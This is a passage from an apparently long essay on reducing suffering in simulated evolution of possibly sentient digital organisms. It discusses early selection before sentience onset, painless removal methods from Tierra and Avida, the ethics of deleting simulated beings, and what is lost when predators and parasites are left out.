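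A designer can also increase the selection intensity by breeding from a smaller share of the population. The intensity is about 1.75 when the best 10% breed and about 2.67 when the best 1% do. A program that grew a million embryos and bred from the best 10,000 would therefore make 91% as much progress as direct selection of the best 10%, even with a correlation of 0.6.

Heritability may also favour early selection, because an adult's success depends heavily on luck. Suppose the heritability is 0.04 for adult success and 0.36 for the early score. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, and early selection would be 1.8 times as fast as direct selection. The program can make the early score more heritable by growing the same genome several times and averaging the results, which harms nobody if each copy is stopped before it can suffer.

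The genetic correlation probably won't last, though. Genes that improve both traits spread first, so more and more of the remaining variation comes from genes that improve one trait at the expense of the other. If the correlation fell to zero, early scores would keep rising while the adults got no better, and researchers who never ran an adult couldn't detect this. They could check by letting 100 organisms per generation live to step 100, which would add 8,000 life-steps after onset, less than 0.5% of the original 1.7 million.

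### Evidence from trees and children

Foresters select early because trees take years to mature. Yin, Li and Lu (2025), in *Early–Late Correlations of Growth Traits of Eucalyptus urophylla S.T. Blake Clones*, followed 12 eucalyptus clones up to the age of 7.5 years. They measured the efficiency of early selection as

E = r × T_m / T_j

where T_m is the age at harvest and T_j is the age at selection. This rewards early selection for saving time as well as for accuracy. For trees harvested at six years, selecting on volume worked best at 3.5 years, with an efficiency of 1.32. At two years it was 1.07, and at one year it was slightly negative, because the estimated correlation was below zero.

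Yin and colleagues fitted a curve to their correlations, and it gives r ≈ 0.1 for trees a fifth of the way to harvest. If the organisms in the reference example were like these trees, selection at step 20 would make only a tenth of the usual progress. The estimate is rough because it comes from 12 clones and the curve gives impossible correlations above 1 near harvest.

Other trees are easier to judge when young. Yin and colleagues mention an earlier finding that selection in another eucalyptus worked best between a fifth and a third of the way to harvest. In hybrid poplars, *Comparative Study on Growth Characteristics and Early Selection Efficiency of Hybrid Offspring* found correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 at four to five years, about a third of the way to maturity. *Genetic parameter changes and age−age correlations in Pinus koraiensis growth* compared the volume of Korean pines at various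 ages with their volume at 40. The genetic correlation was above 0.6 from the start, but the correlation between the measured volumes began at about 0.3. A designer who looked only at measured traits could therefore underestimate how well early selection would work.

Some people would simulate evolution to obtain intelligence, which may be especially hard to predict. CU Boulder (2025) describes a study comparing infant tests with adult cognitive ability in 1,098 members of a long-running twin study. According to PsyPost's *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds*, the infant tests predicted adult ability less well than later tests did, and were much less reliable. Infants can presumably suffer already, so a test given before suffering is possible would have to rely on even less information.

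### Scoring neural networks before they learn

Engineers who design neural networks have a similar problem, because they normally have to train a network to find out how good its layout is. To save time, they developed training-free scores, which take seconds to compute from an untrained network. Some scores count the network's connections, while others measure how differently it responds to different inputs. Using these scores is like judging a brain that has grown but has not yet experienced anything.

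The usual measure of success is the rank correlation between the early score and final accuracy, which is 1 if both put the networks in the same order. Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, list 13 such scores, whose rank correlations on one standard image task range from −0.27 to 0.78. *InTrain* (2026) reports about 0.86 for a newer score on the same set of networks. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, combined up to five scores and tested the result on several sets of networks:

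| Networks | Number of parameters alone | Combined score, no training | With about 1% of full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks, varied wiring (NAS-Bench-201) | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Image networks, varied wiring (NAS-Bench-101) | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Networks for several visual tasks | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Image networks, varied width | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Recurrent language networks | – | 0.27 | No reliable gain |

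A correlation of 0.93 would allow early selection with little loss of accuracy, but the same method's correlation drops to 0.27 on an unfamiliar kind of network. An evolving population may likewise produce organisms that the score doesn't suit. For the recurrent networks, performance after the first eight rounds of training gave a correlation of about 0.92 without any other score, so the information that mattered appeared only once learning began. If organisms become sentient before they begin to learn, a score taken before sentience will miss this kind of information.

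Yang and colleagues spread their 1% of training unevenly. They train about 6.4% of the networks for about 15% of the full schedule, then use the results to correct the scores of all the others. In the reference example, the equivalent might be to let 6,400 organisms live 15 steps past the onset, which would add 96,000 life-steps, about 6% of the original total after onset.

A more accurate ranking overall does not always put a better network first. On one task with networks of varied width, the top network after the correction was 67.6% accurate, while the best on a short list of candidates reached 70.7%. A single misleading early result had put the weaker network first. Breeding from thousands of parents should be less vulnerable to such mistakes than picking one winner.

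### Discarding the worst in stages

Successive halving gives every candidate a little training, discards the worst half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats. It can discard candidates that perform poorly at first but would eventually have been the best.

Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025), in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, tested early discarding on networks that predict clicks on advertisements. Each trial began with 256 candidates, and discarding started after 10% of training. When at least 32 candidates remained at the end, the best one was among them in all 100 trials for each of three types of network. The researchers also tried to identify slow starters by extrapolating each candidate's learning curve, the record of how its performance changed. This required fully trained networks as examples, and using the same computation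 to keep more candidates gave better results.

For sentient organisms, those fully trained examples would be whole lives. A more recent method avoids them by using artificial learning curves. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026), in *ICICLE*, trained a predictor on such curves to help a program decide which paused training runs to resume. On a benchmark of 86 tasks, their method did better overall than one that had trained on related tasks. A simulation could pause every organism at step 20 and resume only those with good prospects, but nobody yet knows how to write realistic artificial curves for growing animals.

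Irregular development makes all these methods less reliable. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) examined learning curves, which show how the performance of standard machine-learning methods changes as they get more data. About 14% of the curves were irregular, for example because performance worsened or suddenly improved, and for a simple type of neural network 28% were. Successive halving found the best method less often when the curves frequently crossed. Animals that go through metamorphosis might be an extreme case, since a caterpillar's growth may reveal little about how well the moth will fly.

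Early results can also be informative in evolutionary searches. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, studied programs that use language models to evolve solutions to mathematical problems, with 12 combinations of model and problem. Early progress was strongly correlated with the final result, so the researchers started several search methods at once, dropped the weak runs and gave their computation to the stronger ones. This worked better than using one method picked at random. With sentient organisms, dropping the weak ones early would prevent all their suffering only if they could be identified before they became able to suffer.

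Some early stopping rules shorten tests without changing the result of the search. *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2023) describes a rule by Josh Bongard for evolving robots, which ends a test once the candidate can no longer beat the best in its generation. *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (2025) similarly stops a trial when its accumulated penalty reaches the lowest total so far. Bongard's rule only works with certain kinds of score and when only the best candidate breeds. It would also often end an organism's life after the organism could already feel.

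### What lifetime learning contributes

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed that learning can help evolution find things it would otherwise miss, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. They simulated organisms whose neural network had 20 possible connections and was useful only if all 20 were right. Each connection had one gene, which made it present, made it absent, or left it open to learning. During its life, an organism tried random settings for the open connections and kept them if they produced the one useful network.

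Without learning, a genome with 19 correct genes is no fitter than a genome with none, so evolution can find the good network only by chance, among about a million (2²⁰) combinations. With learning, an organism with a partly correct genome can also find it. Suppose an organism can make 1,000 attempts. With ten genes correct and ten connections left open, each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the organism has a 62% chance of finding the network in its lifetime. With 15 correct genes and five open connections, it needs only 32 attempts on average. If organisms that find the network sooner have more offspring, selection will favour genomes with more correct genes. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), a commentary on the paper, describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

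Hinton and Nowlan's learning populations solved the problem with far fewer than a million organisms, while populations without learning never solved it. A program that scored organisms before they learned would make a learning population evolve like one without learning, because a genome with 15 correct genes and five connections left open to learning would score no better than one that could never learn the solution.

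For such a small problem, a humane program could try more genomes. The reference example grows 100,000 embryos per generation, so it could try a million combinations in about ten generations and then copy the best one. But 40 connections would give about a trillion combinations, and trying them all would take 11 million generations.

Hinton and Nowlan chose an extreme case and acknowledged that learning matters much less if small genetic improvements already raise fitness. More realistic simulations suggest that learning can still matter a lot. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), robots that could learn during their lives moved three to four times as fast as robots that could not, with the same number of fitness evaluations. The learning robots also evolved different bodies, so leaving out learning changes which bodies evolve as well as how quickly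 performance improves.

Some of the benefit of learning could remain if the useful adjustment happens before organisms can suffer. Hinton and Nowlan point out that their argument also applies to development, in which genes can specify a process that adapts as the body grows rather than the final result. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, though, the inherited rewards affect behaviour only through learning, so a score taken at birth would not show whether fear helps prey survive.

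### Choosing the cut-off

Britain's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* specifies when a developing animal gains legal protection in research. It currently protects mammals, birds and reptiles once two-thirds of gestation or incubation has passed, and other vertebrates, including fish, once they can feed independently. It also protects living cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not their embryos.

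These thresholds are reasonable starting points, but they don't measure when sentience begins. An earlier version of the *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* protected mammals, birds and reptiles from halfway through gestation or incubation, and lawmakers later moved the threshold to two-thirds. If a simulation stopped at step 20 but sentience actually began at step 15, 100,000 organisms would each live five steps in which they could suffer, for a total of 500,000 life-steps per generation.

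The rules also fit some simulated organisms badly. Kanagawa and Doya's creatures feed themselves from their first step, so the rule for fish would protect them from birth and leave no time for early selection. The rule for mammals and birds can't be applied to them, because they have no gestation or incubation. Early selection needs a simulation in which organisms grow for a while before they have to feed themselves.

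Since it is uncertain when organisms become able to suffer, a designer can stop earlier than the best estimate of that onset. Suppose the chance that an organism has passed its onset rises steadily from zero at step 10 to certainty at step 30. If the program stops at step 20, each organism lives an average of 2.5 steps after its onset, or 250,000 steps per generation for a population of 100,000. Stopping at step 15 reduces this total to 62,500. The earlier score will be less accurate, but if its genetic correlation with the target trait falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the same progress takes only 20% more generations, and the total number of steps lived after onset still falls by 70%.

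### When the onset moves earlier

A cut-off that is safe in the first generation may not stay safe. Selecting organisms by what they can do at step 20 favours those that develop quickly. If the score depends on brain function, the population may evolve brains that mature sooner, and sentience may begin earlier too. Nothing in the program would counteract this change, because organisms do not lose points for being able to suffer.

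Suppose the onset comes one step earlier every 20 generations. It reaches step 15 after 100 generations and step 3 after 340. By then, all 100,000 organisms live 17 steps after their onset, for a total of 1.7 million life-steps per generation, the same as without early selection.

Learning could also make suffering possible earlier in life if some organisms still live to adulthood and breed. *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (2021) describes how behaviours that early generations learn over a lifetime can gradually become instincts (the Baldwin effect). *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) notes that genes can come to determine traits that earlier generations had to develop or learn. An animal born able to recognise a predator might also be born able to fear it. But the effect could instead make early suffering less likely, because a fixed reflex may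 need less conscious experience than a learned response. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, there was also little pressure to fix the last few connections genetically, because learning found them so quickly.

A designer could tie the cut-off to a stage of development instead of a step number. For example, the program could stop each organism just before its pain system connects to the rest of its brain. This resembles the legal rule for fish, which depends on what the animal can do rather than its age. Such a cut-off works only while the population keeps a recognisable pain system, and evolution might produce suffering in some other way.

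The program could instead forbid mutations that make the nervous system mature earlier, or subtract points from organisms that mature early. Subtracting points is weaker, because a large enough advantage elsewhere in the score would outweigh the penalty. Forbidding the mutations is safer if the designer knows which genes control the timing, but then the simulation couldn't be used to study how that timing evolves.

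## Painless removal in place of death by starvation or predation

Organisms that live long enough to become sentient still have to make room for the next generation. In nature, most die of starvation, disease or predation. A program can instead delete an organism between two time steps, let it live on without breeding, or save its state to disk. Selection can continue in all three cases, as long as some organisms leave more offspring than others.

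### Deaths and missing offspring

Thomas Ray, a biologist who wrote the early artificial-life program Tierra, argues in *Artificial Death* (1995) that death is essential because evolution involves repeated selection, "which implies differential death". Population geneticists use "death" more loosely. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) count as a "selective death" any loss that helps to change gene frequencies, including offspring that parents never produce, because lower fertility has the same mathematical effect as higher mortality. If 1,000 parents of one type have six offspring each and parents of the most fertile type have ten each, the 4,000 offspring that the first type didn't have count as selective deaths.

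Many deaths in nature also contribute nothing to adaptation. Matheson and colleagues analysed records of 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight sets of conditions. The proportion of deaths that were selective ranged from 8.5% to 95%. At the low end of that range, about 82,000 of the reference example's 90,000 early deaths per generation would contribute nothing to adaptation, and the program could avoid them by producing fewer young. At the high end, it could avoid only 4,500 this way.

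Replacing deaths with infertility changes some results. *Population Genetics Meets Ecology* (Chevy, Min and colleagues, 2025) simulated a useful gene variant that raised either survival or fertility, with the two effects adjusted so that the variant initially spread at the same speed. When the variant raised fertility, the population grew more and its average age fell. If each organism has one offspring per time step on average, and two copies of the survival variant raise survival by 5%, the paper's formulas give a final population 10% larger with the survival variant and 20% larger with the matching fertility variant. That difference would matter to an ecologist, but probably not to someone searching for a good design.

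### How Tierra and Avida remove organisms

Tierra's organisms are short programs that copy themselves inside a fixed amount of memory. Ray (1995), in *Mortality*, describes a "reaper" that starts killing them when the memory fills to a set level, such as 80%. Newborns join the bottom of a queue, and the reaper always kills the organism at the top. An organism that makes an error moves up one place, unless the one ahead has made more errors. It can move down a place by successfully executing either of two difficult instructions. Badly flawed programs therefore die early, and the risk of death generally rises with age. The reaper kills an organism by freeing its memory, so there is no period of starvation.

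An arms race can evolve even in a world where every death is an instant deletion, as it did in Tierra. Ofria and Wilke's *Avida* reports that Tierra's first run began with a program 80 lines long, whose descendants shrank because shorter programs take less time to copy. Some then became parasites, losing essential parts of their code and using their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved ways to evade the parasites, the parasites evolved ways around these defences, and some hosts caused parasites to copy the host's genome. In sentient organisms, though, the parasitism itself might hurt.

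Avida, a later system that Ofria helped to create, has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one organism. By default, an organism dies only when a newborn takes its cell. If the program chooses the cell at random, about half the organisms die before they have any offspring. Replacing the oldest organism in the neighbourhood instead causes fewer early deaths, gives nearly all organisms a similar chance to reproduce, and makes evolution faster. But switching off death can ruin an experiment, because a population may lose the ability to copy itself and then remain in memory indefinitely.

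Ray lists several other methods. In a system by Barton-Davis, an organism's processor became less reliable with age, and the organism died when every operation failed. This would be a bad choice for sentient organisms, because a failing body may be painful. Gray's system, which gave each organism six attempts at reproduction and then ended its life, seems kinder. Skipper added a "suicide" instruction, and the winning strategy was to carry the instruction without executing it and get other organisms to execute it. A designer should therefore keep the means of removal out of the organisms' reach, or they may evolve to use it against each other.

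### How fast truncation selection works

Truncation selection, in which only organisms above a cut-off breed, can be much more precise than starvation. The breeder's equation shows how much this precision is worth. Suppose a trait such as running speed follows a bell curve, and a share p of the population breeds. If the cut-off is z standard deviations above the average, the parents' average advantage in standard deviations is

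i = (1/p) ∫ x φ(x) dx = φ(z)/p

The integral runs from z upwards, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The second step works because the slope of φ(x) is −xφ(x). When the top 10% breed, z is 1.282 and φ(z) is 0.1755, which gives an intensity i of 1.755.

Offspring inherit only the heritable part of this advantage. If h² is the heritability and σ is the trait's standard deviation, the average changes in one generation by

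R = h² × i × σ

With a heritability of 0.4, the trait moves 0.70 standard deviations per generation. Suppose instead that starvation decides who breeds, and that survival depends partly on running speed and partly on luck. If the correlation between speed and survival prospects is r, the parents' advantage in speed shrinks to r × i × σ. With r = 0.5, luck and other causes account for three-quarters of the variation in survival prospects, and the trait moves only 0.35 standard deviations per generation.

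A designer can use the extra precision to reduce the number of early deaths. Deleting all but the fastest 10% would achieve in 500 generations what starvation achieves in 1,000. Alternatively, the program could match the original pace by breeding from the fastest 45%, a selection intensity of about 0.88. The reference example would then need only about 22,000 newborns per generation to supply its 10,000 breeders, and would remove 12,000 of them early instead of 90,000. Fewer births would also mean fewer new mutations, which could slow evolution over a long simulation.

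For a given number of parents, choosing the organisms with the highest trait values gives the largest possible average advantage, but the cut-off does not have to be exact. If the program's measurements contain random error with half the standard deviation of the trait, the parents' average advantage falls only from 1.755 to 1.57 standard deviations.

These calculations are reliable only in the short term. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter, says that the response to the first generation of selection is reasonably predictable and that later responses are much less so. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, writes that the initial genetic variances are essentially useless for predicting the long-term response. The response starts to change immediately, because parents that are all fast have less varied offspring. In a standard model with sexual reproduction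 and many genes of small effect, it falls from 0.70 in the first generation to about 0.61 in the second.

### Soft and hard selection

A program that always breeds from the best 10,000 organisms gets 10,000 breeders even if the whole generation is badly adapted. Geneticists call this soft selection. The mailing-list post *Soft selection* quotes a textbook that traces this term and its opposite, hard selection, to work by Wallace in 1968. Under hard selection, an organism's fate depends on how well it suits the environment, regardless of how well its rivals do, so the population can shrink or die out. According to the review *The ecological causes and consequences of hard and soft selection*, soft selection generally affects which individuals survive and reproduce but not how many. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* describes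 soft selection as competition for a limited number of "ecological vacancies".

Replacing starvation with a fixed quota of breeders can hide extinctions. *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition* compares two breeding rules in a model of foraging animals. In the main version, animals had 500 steps to reach a minimum condition for breeding. In the alternative, the program waited until the first 10% had passed a cut-off and bred from them. Extinctions no longer occurred under the second rule because it had no time limit, but moderate to strong competition still favoured greater "nutritional latitude", the feeding trait under study. The second rule would therefore have served a study of that trait almost as well, but it could not have been used to study extinction.

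A program can also keep hard selection while removing organisms painlessly, by deleting any that fail to meet an absolute standard. Chevy and colleagues simulated pikas, small mountain mammals, on a warming map of the Rocky Mountains. If the temperature where a pika lived went below −5 °C or above 28 °C during the year, the program removed it. When temperatures varied a lot from year to year, one or a few bad years could devastate the population, but the program did not simulate any pika freezing.

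Their model of monarch butterflies handles competition for food in a similar way. Caterpillars collect food from nearby milkweed plants for two weeks, and each gets less when more of them share a plant. The program then checks each caterpillar's total once. A caterpillar with all the food it needs survives, and one with 60% of it has a 60% chance of surviving. In a detailed simulation, this check would let food shortages determine which caterpillars die without simulating the last stage of starvation, though they might still be hungry before the check.

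### Deletion, infertility and storage in the reference example

The table compares these options under the earlier assumptions that each organism has a 10% chance of being sentient, ordinary life has an intensity of 1, and the last two steps before a painful death are twenty times as bad. Progress is given in standard deviations of the trait and calculated with a heritability of 0.4, on the assumption that luck halves the effect of selection under starvation and predation and that the program measures the trait accurately in the other cases.

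| | Newborns | Life-steps | Exposure | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation or predation at step 30 | 100,000 | 3.7 million | 712,000 | 0.35 |
| Painless deletion at step 30 | 100,000 | 3.7 million | 370,000 | 0.70 |
| Painless deletion, fewer newborns | 22,000 | 1.4 million | 137,000 | 0.35 |
| Infertility and a full life | 100,000 | 10 million | 1,000,000 | 0.70 |
| Infertility, fewer newborns | 37,000 | 3.7 million | 370,000 | 0.49 |
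| Infertility, fewest newborns | 22,000 | 2.2 million | 222,000 | 0.35 |

Over 1,000 generations, deletion at step 30 prevents 90 million painful deaths but saves no life-steps. The program also has to keep the last two steps from being painful, for example by stopping a predator before it bites. Deleting the organisms at step 28 would be simpler and save 180,000 life-steps per generation.

If all 100,000 organisms live to step 100 and only 10,000 of them breed, the simulation runs 2.7 times as many life-steps and needs proportionally more computing. Exposure is even higher than in the original simulation. With the same number of newborns, infertility reduces exposure only if dying is more than 36 times as bad as ordinary life. But the exposure formula leaves out pleasure. If ordinary life is pleasant, infertility adds 6.3 million good life-steps per generation, which may be the best reason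 to choose it.

Infertility is more practical with fewer newborns. With 37,000 newborns, every organism can live to step 100 for the same total number of life-steps as before, and the trait still changes faster than under starvation. Infertility also lets the program select breeders using data from nearly their whole lives, while deletion at step 30 limits it to data from the first 30 steps.

The infertile organisms still need food and space. The 100,000-newborn version has ten times as many adults to feed, so starvation will return if the food supply stays the same. A designer could move the infertile organisms to a separate habitat, which would also stop them competing with the breeders. In a social species, though, separating relatives could cause distress and remove help with raising the young. Deletion could also cause distress if a mother keeps looking for offspring that have vanished.

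Storage also has a precedent in Tierra. An article in the University of Delaware's *Messenger* describes a "gene banker" that saved interesting creatures to disk so that Ray could put them into later experiments. Saving a Tierran organism's code preserves most of the organism. A detailed simulated animal would need a record of its whole brain and body, because its genome doesn't contain its memories. If each record took up one gigabyte, storing the 90 million organisms removed in one run would take 90 petabytes.

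### What the simulation can no longer study

When programmers remove organisms according to a score, they also decide what counts as success. Crow and Kimura point out in *Some Genetic Problems in Natural Populations* that a breeder can select for any characteristic, whereas in nature the only criterion is the probability of surviving and leaving descendants. Ray wanted the organisms in Tierra to evolve by that natural criterion, and according to *Artificial Life* (1992), he thought it crucial to let the system find its own fitness. A programmer who had scored Tierra's organisms on the completeness of their code would have deleted the first parasites and prevented the arms race that followed.

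The breeding rule can also change behaviour that the programmer never meant to select for. Suppose one organism always collects 5 units of food, while another gambles and gets either 10 or nothing with equal probability. If the number of offspring is proportional to food, both have the same number on average. If an organism needs at least 8 units to breed, only the gambler can breed. If it needs 4, the cautious organism always breeds and the gambler does so half the time. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history, and population size* compares such rules in simulations and finds that they help determine which attitude to risk evolves.

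A programmer can avoid choosing a fitness score by letting events in the simulated world trigger removal. For example, the program could delete an animal as soon as a predator catches it or its energy reaches zero. Fitness would still depend on the organisms' interactions, and the simulation would leave out only what happens after the trigger. If one in twenty captured prey would have escaped, the program could release one in twenty at random, but prey could not evolve to become better at escaping after capture.

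Painless removal does not stop animals from evolving to suffer earlier in their lives. If the program deletes animals when their energy falls to 5, an animal that feels terrible at 6 may look for food more urgently than one that feels fine, and so leave more offspring. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, prey simply died when a predator caught them, but negative rewards for seeing predators still often evolved.

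Painless removal may also prevent ageing from evolving. If the program always removes the oldest organism, or removes each organism after 100 steps, a body that could last twice as long has no advantage. Researchers can avoid this by letting genes influence the chance of removal. In the simulation described in *Predation has small, short-term, and in certain conditions random effects*, the rate at which a prey animal's risk of death rises with age can evolve. Since that risk is a probability per time step, a program could draw a random number to decide whether to delete the animal, without simulating a slow decline.

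Removing organisms at random can still affect how a population evolves. *Evolution of drug‐tolerant nematode populations in response to density reduction* reports an experiment in which some groups of worms were exposed to a drug and others lost adults at random. Survival in the randomly culled groups changed in the same direction as in the drug-treated groups, but by less. Culling adults may have caused this change by leaving fewer larvae to compete for food. Similarly, if a program deletes weak organisms promptly instead of letting them slowly starve, the others have more to eat, and selection for finding scarce food may weaken.

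### Whether painless deletion harms a sentient organism

On one view, deletion cannot harm an organism that feels nothing as it happens and no longer exists afterwards. The exposure formula implies the same. But that view also implies that deleting a happy organism for no reason would not be wrong, which many people would find hard to accept.

The usual alternative is the deprivation account, on which death is bad for an organism because it takes away a future that would have been good. In the reference example, each organism deleted at step 30 could have lived another 70 steps. For 90,000 organisms, that is 6.3 million life-steps, the same number that infertility would add. Deletion is a large loss if those steps would have been mostly good, but a mercy if they would have been mostly miserable. A common refinement gives less weight to a lost future when the creature has few memories, plans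 or other psychological links to it. Deleting an insect-like organism would then be a minor harm at most, while deleting an ape-like one could be a serious harm.

A programmer who sets the food supply can't treat starvation as unavoidable. This is a reason to doubt that deletion deprives an organism of nothing just because it would have starved at step 30 anyway. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a company emulates a human brain, calls the emulation Emma, and routinely deletes copies of her during testing. Bradley and Saad think the company's best defence may be that its other mistreatment of Emma would make living on worse for her than destruction. But the company also has to justify that mistreatment. The comparison is imperfect, because Emma has the mental abilities of an adult human and most organisms in a simulation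 of evolution would not have them.

Another defence is that removal makes room for others. Ray told the *Messenger* that without the reaper, "there wouldn't be any room for anyone else to be born". Someone who cares only about the total amount of well-being might conclude that organisms are replaceable, so that deleting one does no harm overall if another with an equally good life takes its place. If every step of life were equally pleasant, this person would have no preference between spending a budget of 3.7 million life-steps on 100,000 organisms, most with short lives, and spending it on 37,000 with full ones.

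Bradley and Saad reject similar reasoning. They argue that a benefit to one being can't make up for a wrong to another, just as a thief can't make up for a theft by giving a generous gift to a stranger. They also consider the defence that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would otherwise never have existed. They reply by quoting Schwitzgebel, who points out that having supported a colleague's pay rise does not justify punching her in the nose. This shows that past benefits do not excuse a wrong, but it doesn't settle whether painless deletion is wrong, because it is disputed whether a simulated fish has a right to go on living, whereas a colleague clearly has a right not to be punched.

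They compare giving an AI system pleasure to offset harm with letting a cow live happily before killing it painlessly. They leave open whether this is acceptable in principle, but note that most cows don't get such a life because many buyers prefer cheaper meat. Simulated organisms might not get one either, since each additional pleasant step of the simulation uses computing power.

Copying an animal before deleting it could reduce the harm. Bradley and Saad object to Emma's deletion because it leaves nothing of her. If a program copied an animal at step 29, deleted the original at step 30 and let the copy live on, only the memories of a single step would be lost. This would do little harm if survival consists in the continuation of memories and character, but if the copy is a different individual, the original would still have died. An organism does not survive in this way through its offspring,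 because they inherit its genes but not its memories.

An organism that the program pauses and later resumes has presumably lost nothing, much like a person after dreamless sleep. If nobody resumes it, the outcome for the organism is the same as deletion. If an organism has 70 steps left to live and a 1% chance of being resumed, storing it adds an average of 0.7 steps of life, which benefits the organism only if whoever resumes it treats it well. But if researchers later conclude that removal wronged the organisms, they can still give the stored ones the rest of their lives.

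## What evolution loses when predators and famine are removed

Painlessly removing an animal spares it the worst moment of a hunt or famine, but by then it may have spent much of its life afraid or hungry. Leaving out predators and food shortages could prevent more of this suffering, but different organisms would then evolve.

Predation selects for prey that notice danger early and choose good escape routes, and it keeps prey numbers down. Because predators evolve too, a defence that works now may fail later. Food scarcity also limits numbers and selects for animals that find food efficiently. In nature, these pressures come with fear, injury and hunger, but a programmer may be able to keep some of the pressures without those experiences.

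Removing only the predators could increase suffering. Unless births also fall, most of the young will still die before they breed, and more of them will starve. Suppose predators cause all 90,000 early deaths in the reference example, and without them the same organisms would starve over ten steps, at ten times the ordinary intensity of suffering. Exposure would rise from 712,000 units per generation to about 1.2 million.

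Adding food doesn't solve this problem while the predators remain. When Kanagawa and Doya made food grow back 20% faster, the average number of predators rose from 23 to 25 and the number of prey fell from 349 to 342. Extinctions were so common that only 5 of the 13 runs were usable. A humane design therefore has to limit births as well.

### Prey that evolved with and without predators

*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) is the most direct test of what predators contribute. The experiments used Avida, in which the organisms are small programs. Each organism moved around a grid and had to eat ten units of food before it could reproduce. In 30 populations, mutations could produce an instruction for attacking others, and predators evolved. In another 30, mutations could not produce that instruction. Each population ran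 for about 19,500 prey generations.

The researchers also kept prey numbers comparable. In runs without predators, the program capped the population at 700 by removing organisms at random, and in runs with predators, attacks failed whenever there were fewer than 700 prey.

| Measure in prey | With predators | Without predators |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that read a sensor | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| Instructions that used sensor data | 9.4% | 5.0% |
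| Distance travelled through the space of possible behaviours (median) | 11,222 | 6,399 |
| Change in fitness when blinded to food | 9.8% loss | Under 1% |
| Contests won out of 30 (median) | 23.5 | 7 |

The contests in the last row took place in worlds without predators, where one might expect prey that evolved without them to have the advantage. Wagner and colleagues think that prey found food using skills that had evolved for detecting predators. Someone who only wants a good forager may therefore get a worse one by leaving predators out.

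Predators also kept changing what the prey had to adapt to. The rate of successful attacks on prey fell by about a third over the experiment, including during periods when the prey's use of sensor data hardly changed. The prey were finding different ways to escape that were not always more complicated. A more complicated landscape was no substitute for predators, since barriers that blocked movement had no detectable effect on how much the prey used their sensors.

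Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls that drained 10 units of energy from a creature that fell in. Fear of the pitfalls did not evolve in any of the five runs they report. Instead, the creatures evolved to find the sight of pitfalls rewarding, probably because food accumulated around the pitfalls. Unlike predators, pitfalls don't move or multiply, and a single fall often doesn't kill, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

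Wagner and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of killing either. Prey lost 10% of their stored food in each attack they survived, which delayed breeding, so some of the pressure to avoid predators came from attacks that didn't kill.

### Parasites and complex traits

*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) studied parasites in Avida. Hosts obtained resources by computing any of nine logic functions. The simplest functions need one elementary operation, and the hardest, EQU, needs five. Harder functions brought no extra resources. A parasite could infect a host if both computed at least one of the same functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time.

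EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. The parasites could often compute four or five functions, including some that hosts had already abandoned. Hosts therefore could not escape for long by returning to an old function, and had to find new and usually harder ones. Further experiments changed how the parasites behaved:

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
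|---|---|
| None | Low |
| Evolving together with the hosts | Highest |
| Removed halfway through | Fell, but stayed above the level without parasites |
| Fixed mixture from the midpoint of an earlier run | Intermediate |
| Replay of the changes in an earlier run | Intermediate |
| One host and one parasite at a time, for 50 rounds | No different from no parasites |

The replayed parasites changed over time but didn't respond to the hosts they faced. They produced only part of the effect, which suggests that both change and the ability to respond matter in an opponent.

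EQU can also evolve without parasites. Zaman and colleagues mention an earlier study by Lenski and colleagues in which it evolved in 23 of 50 populations because the program gave larger rewards for harder functions. The settings differed in some respects, so 23 and 17 aren't precisely comparable, but the earlier study shows that a series of rewards can replace an opponent when the designer knows which simpler skills lead to the desired one. Opponents are most useful when the designer doesn't know these intermediate steps and so can't set up such rewards.

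A greater variety of food can replace some of the effects of parasites. In *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity*, Acosta and Zaman (2022) kept the total food supply constant but divided it among 1, 4, 10 or 20 resources. Hosts with four resources and no parasites became as diverse as hosts with one resource and parasites. With 10 or 20 resources, parasites reduced diversity. But hosts that evolved with parasites performed harder tasks regardless of the number of resources. A designer who wants many kinds of organism could therefore provide many kinds of food instead of parasites, though this would be less effective at producing complex abilities.

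Research on living microbes also suggests that enemies alone don't create diversity. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes an experiment in which bacteria and the viruses that infect them diversified together. Later work found that this diversification depended largely on bacteria growing on the container walls, which gave them a refuge. Without refuges, resistant bacteria replaced vulnerable ones.

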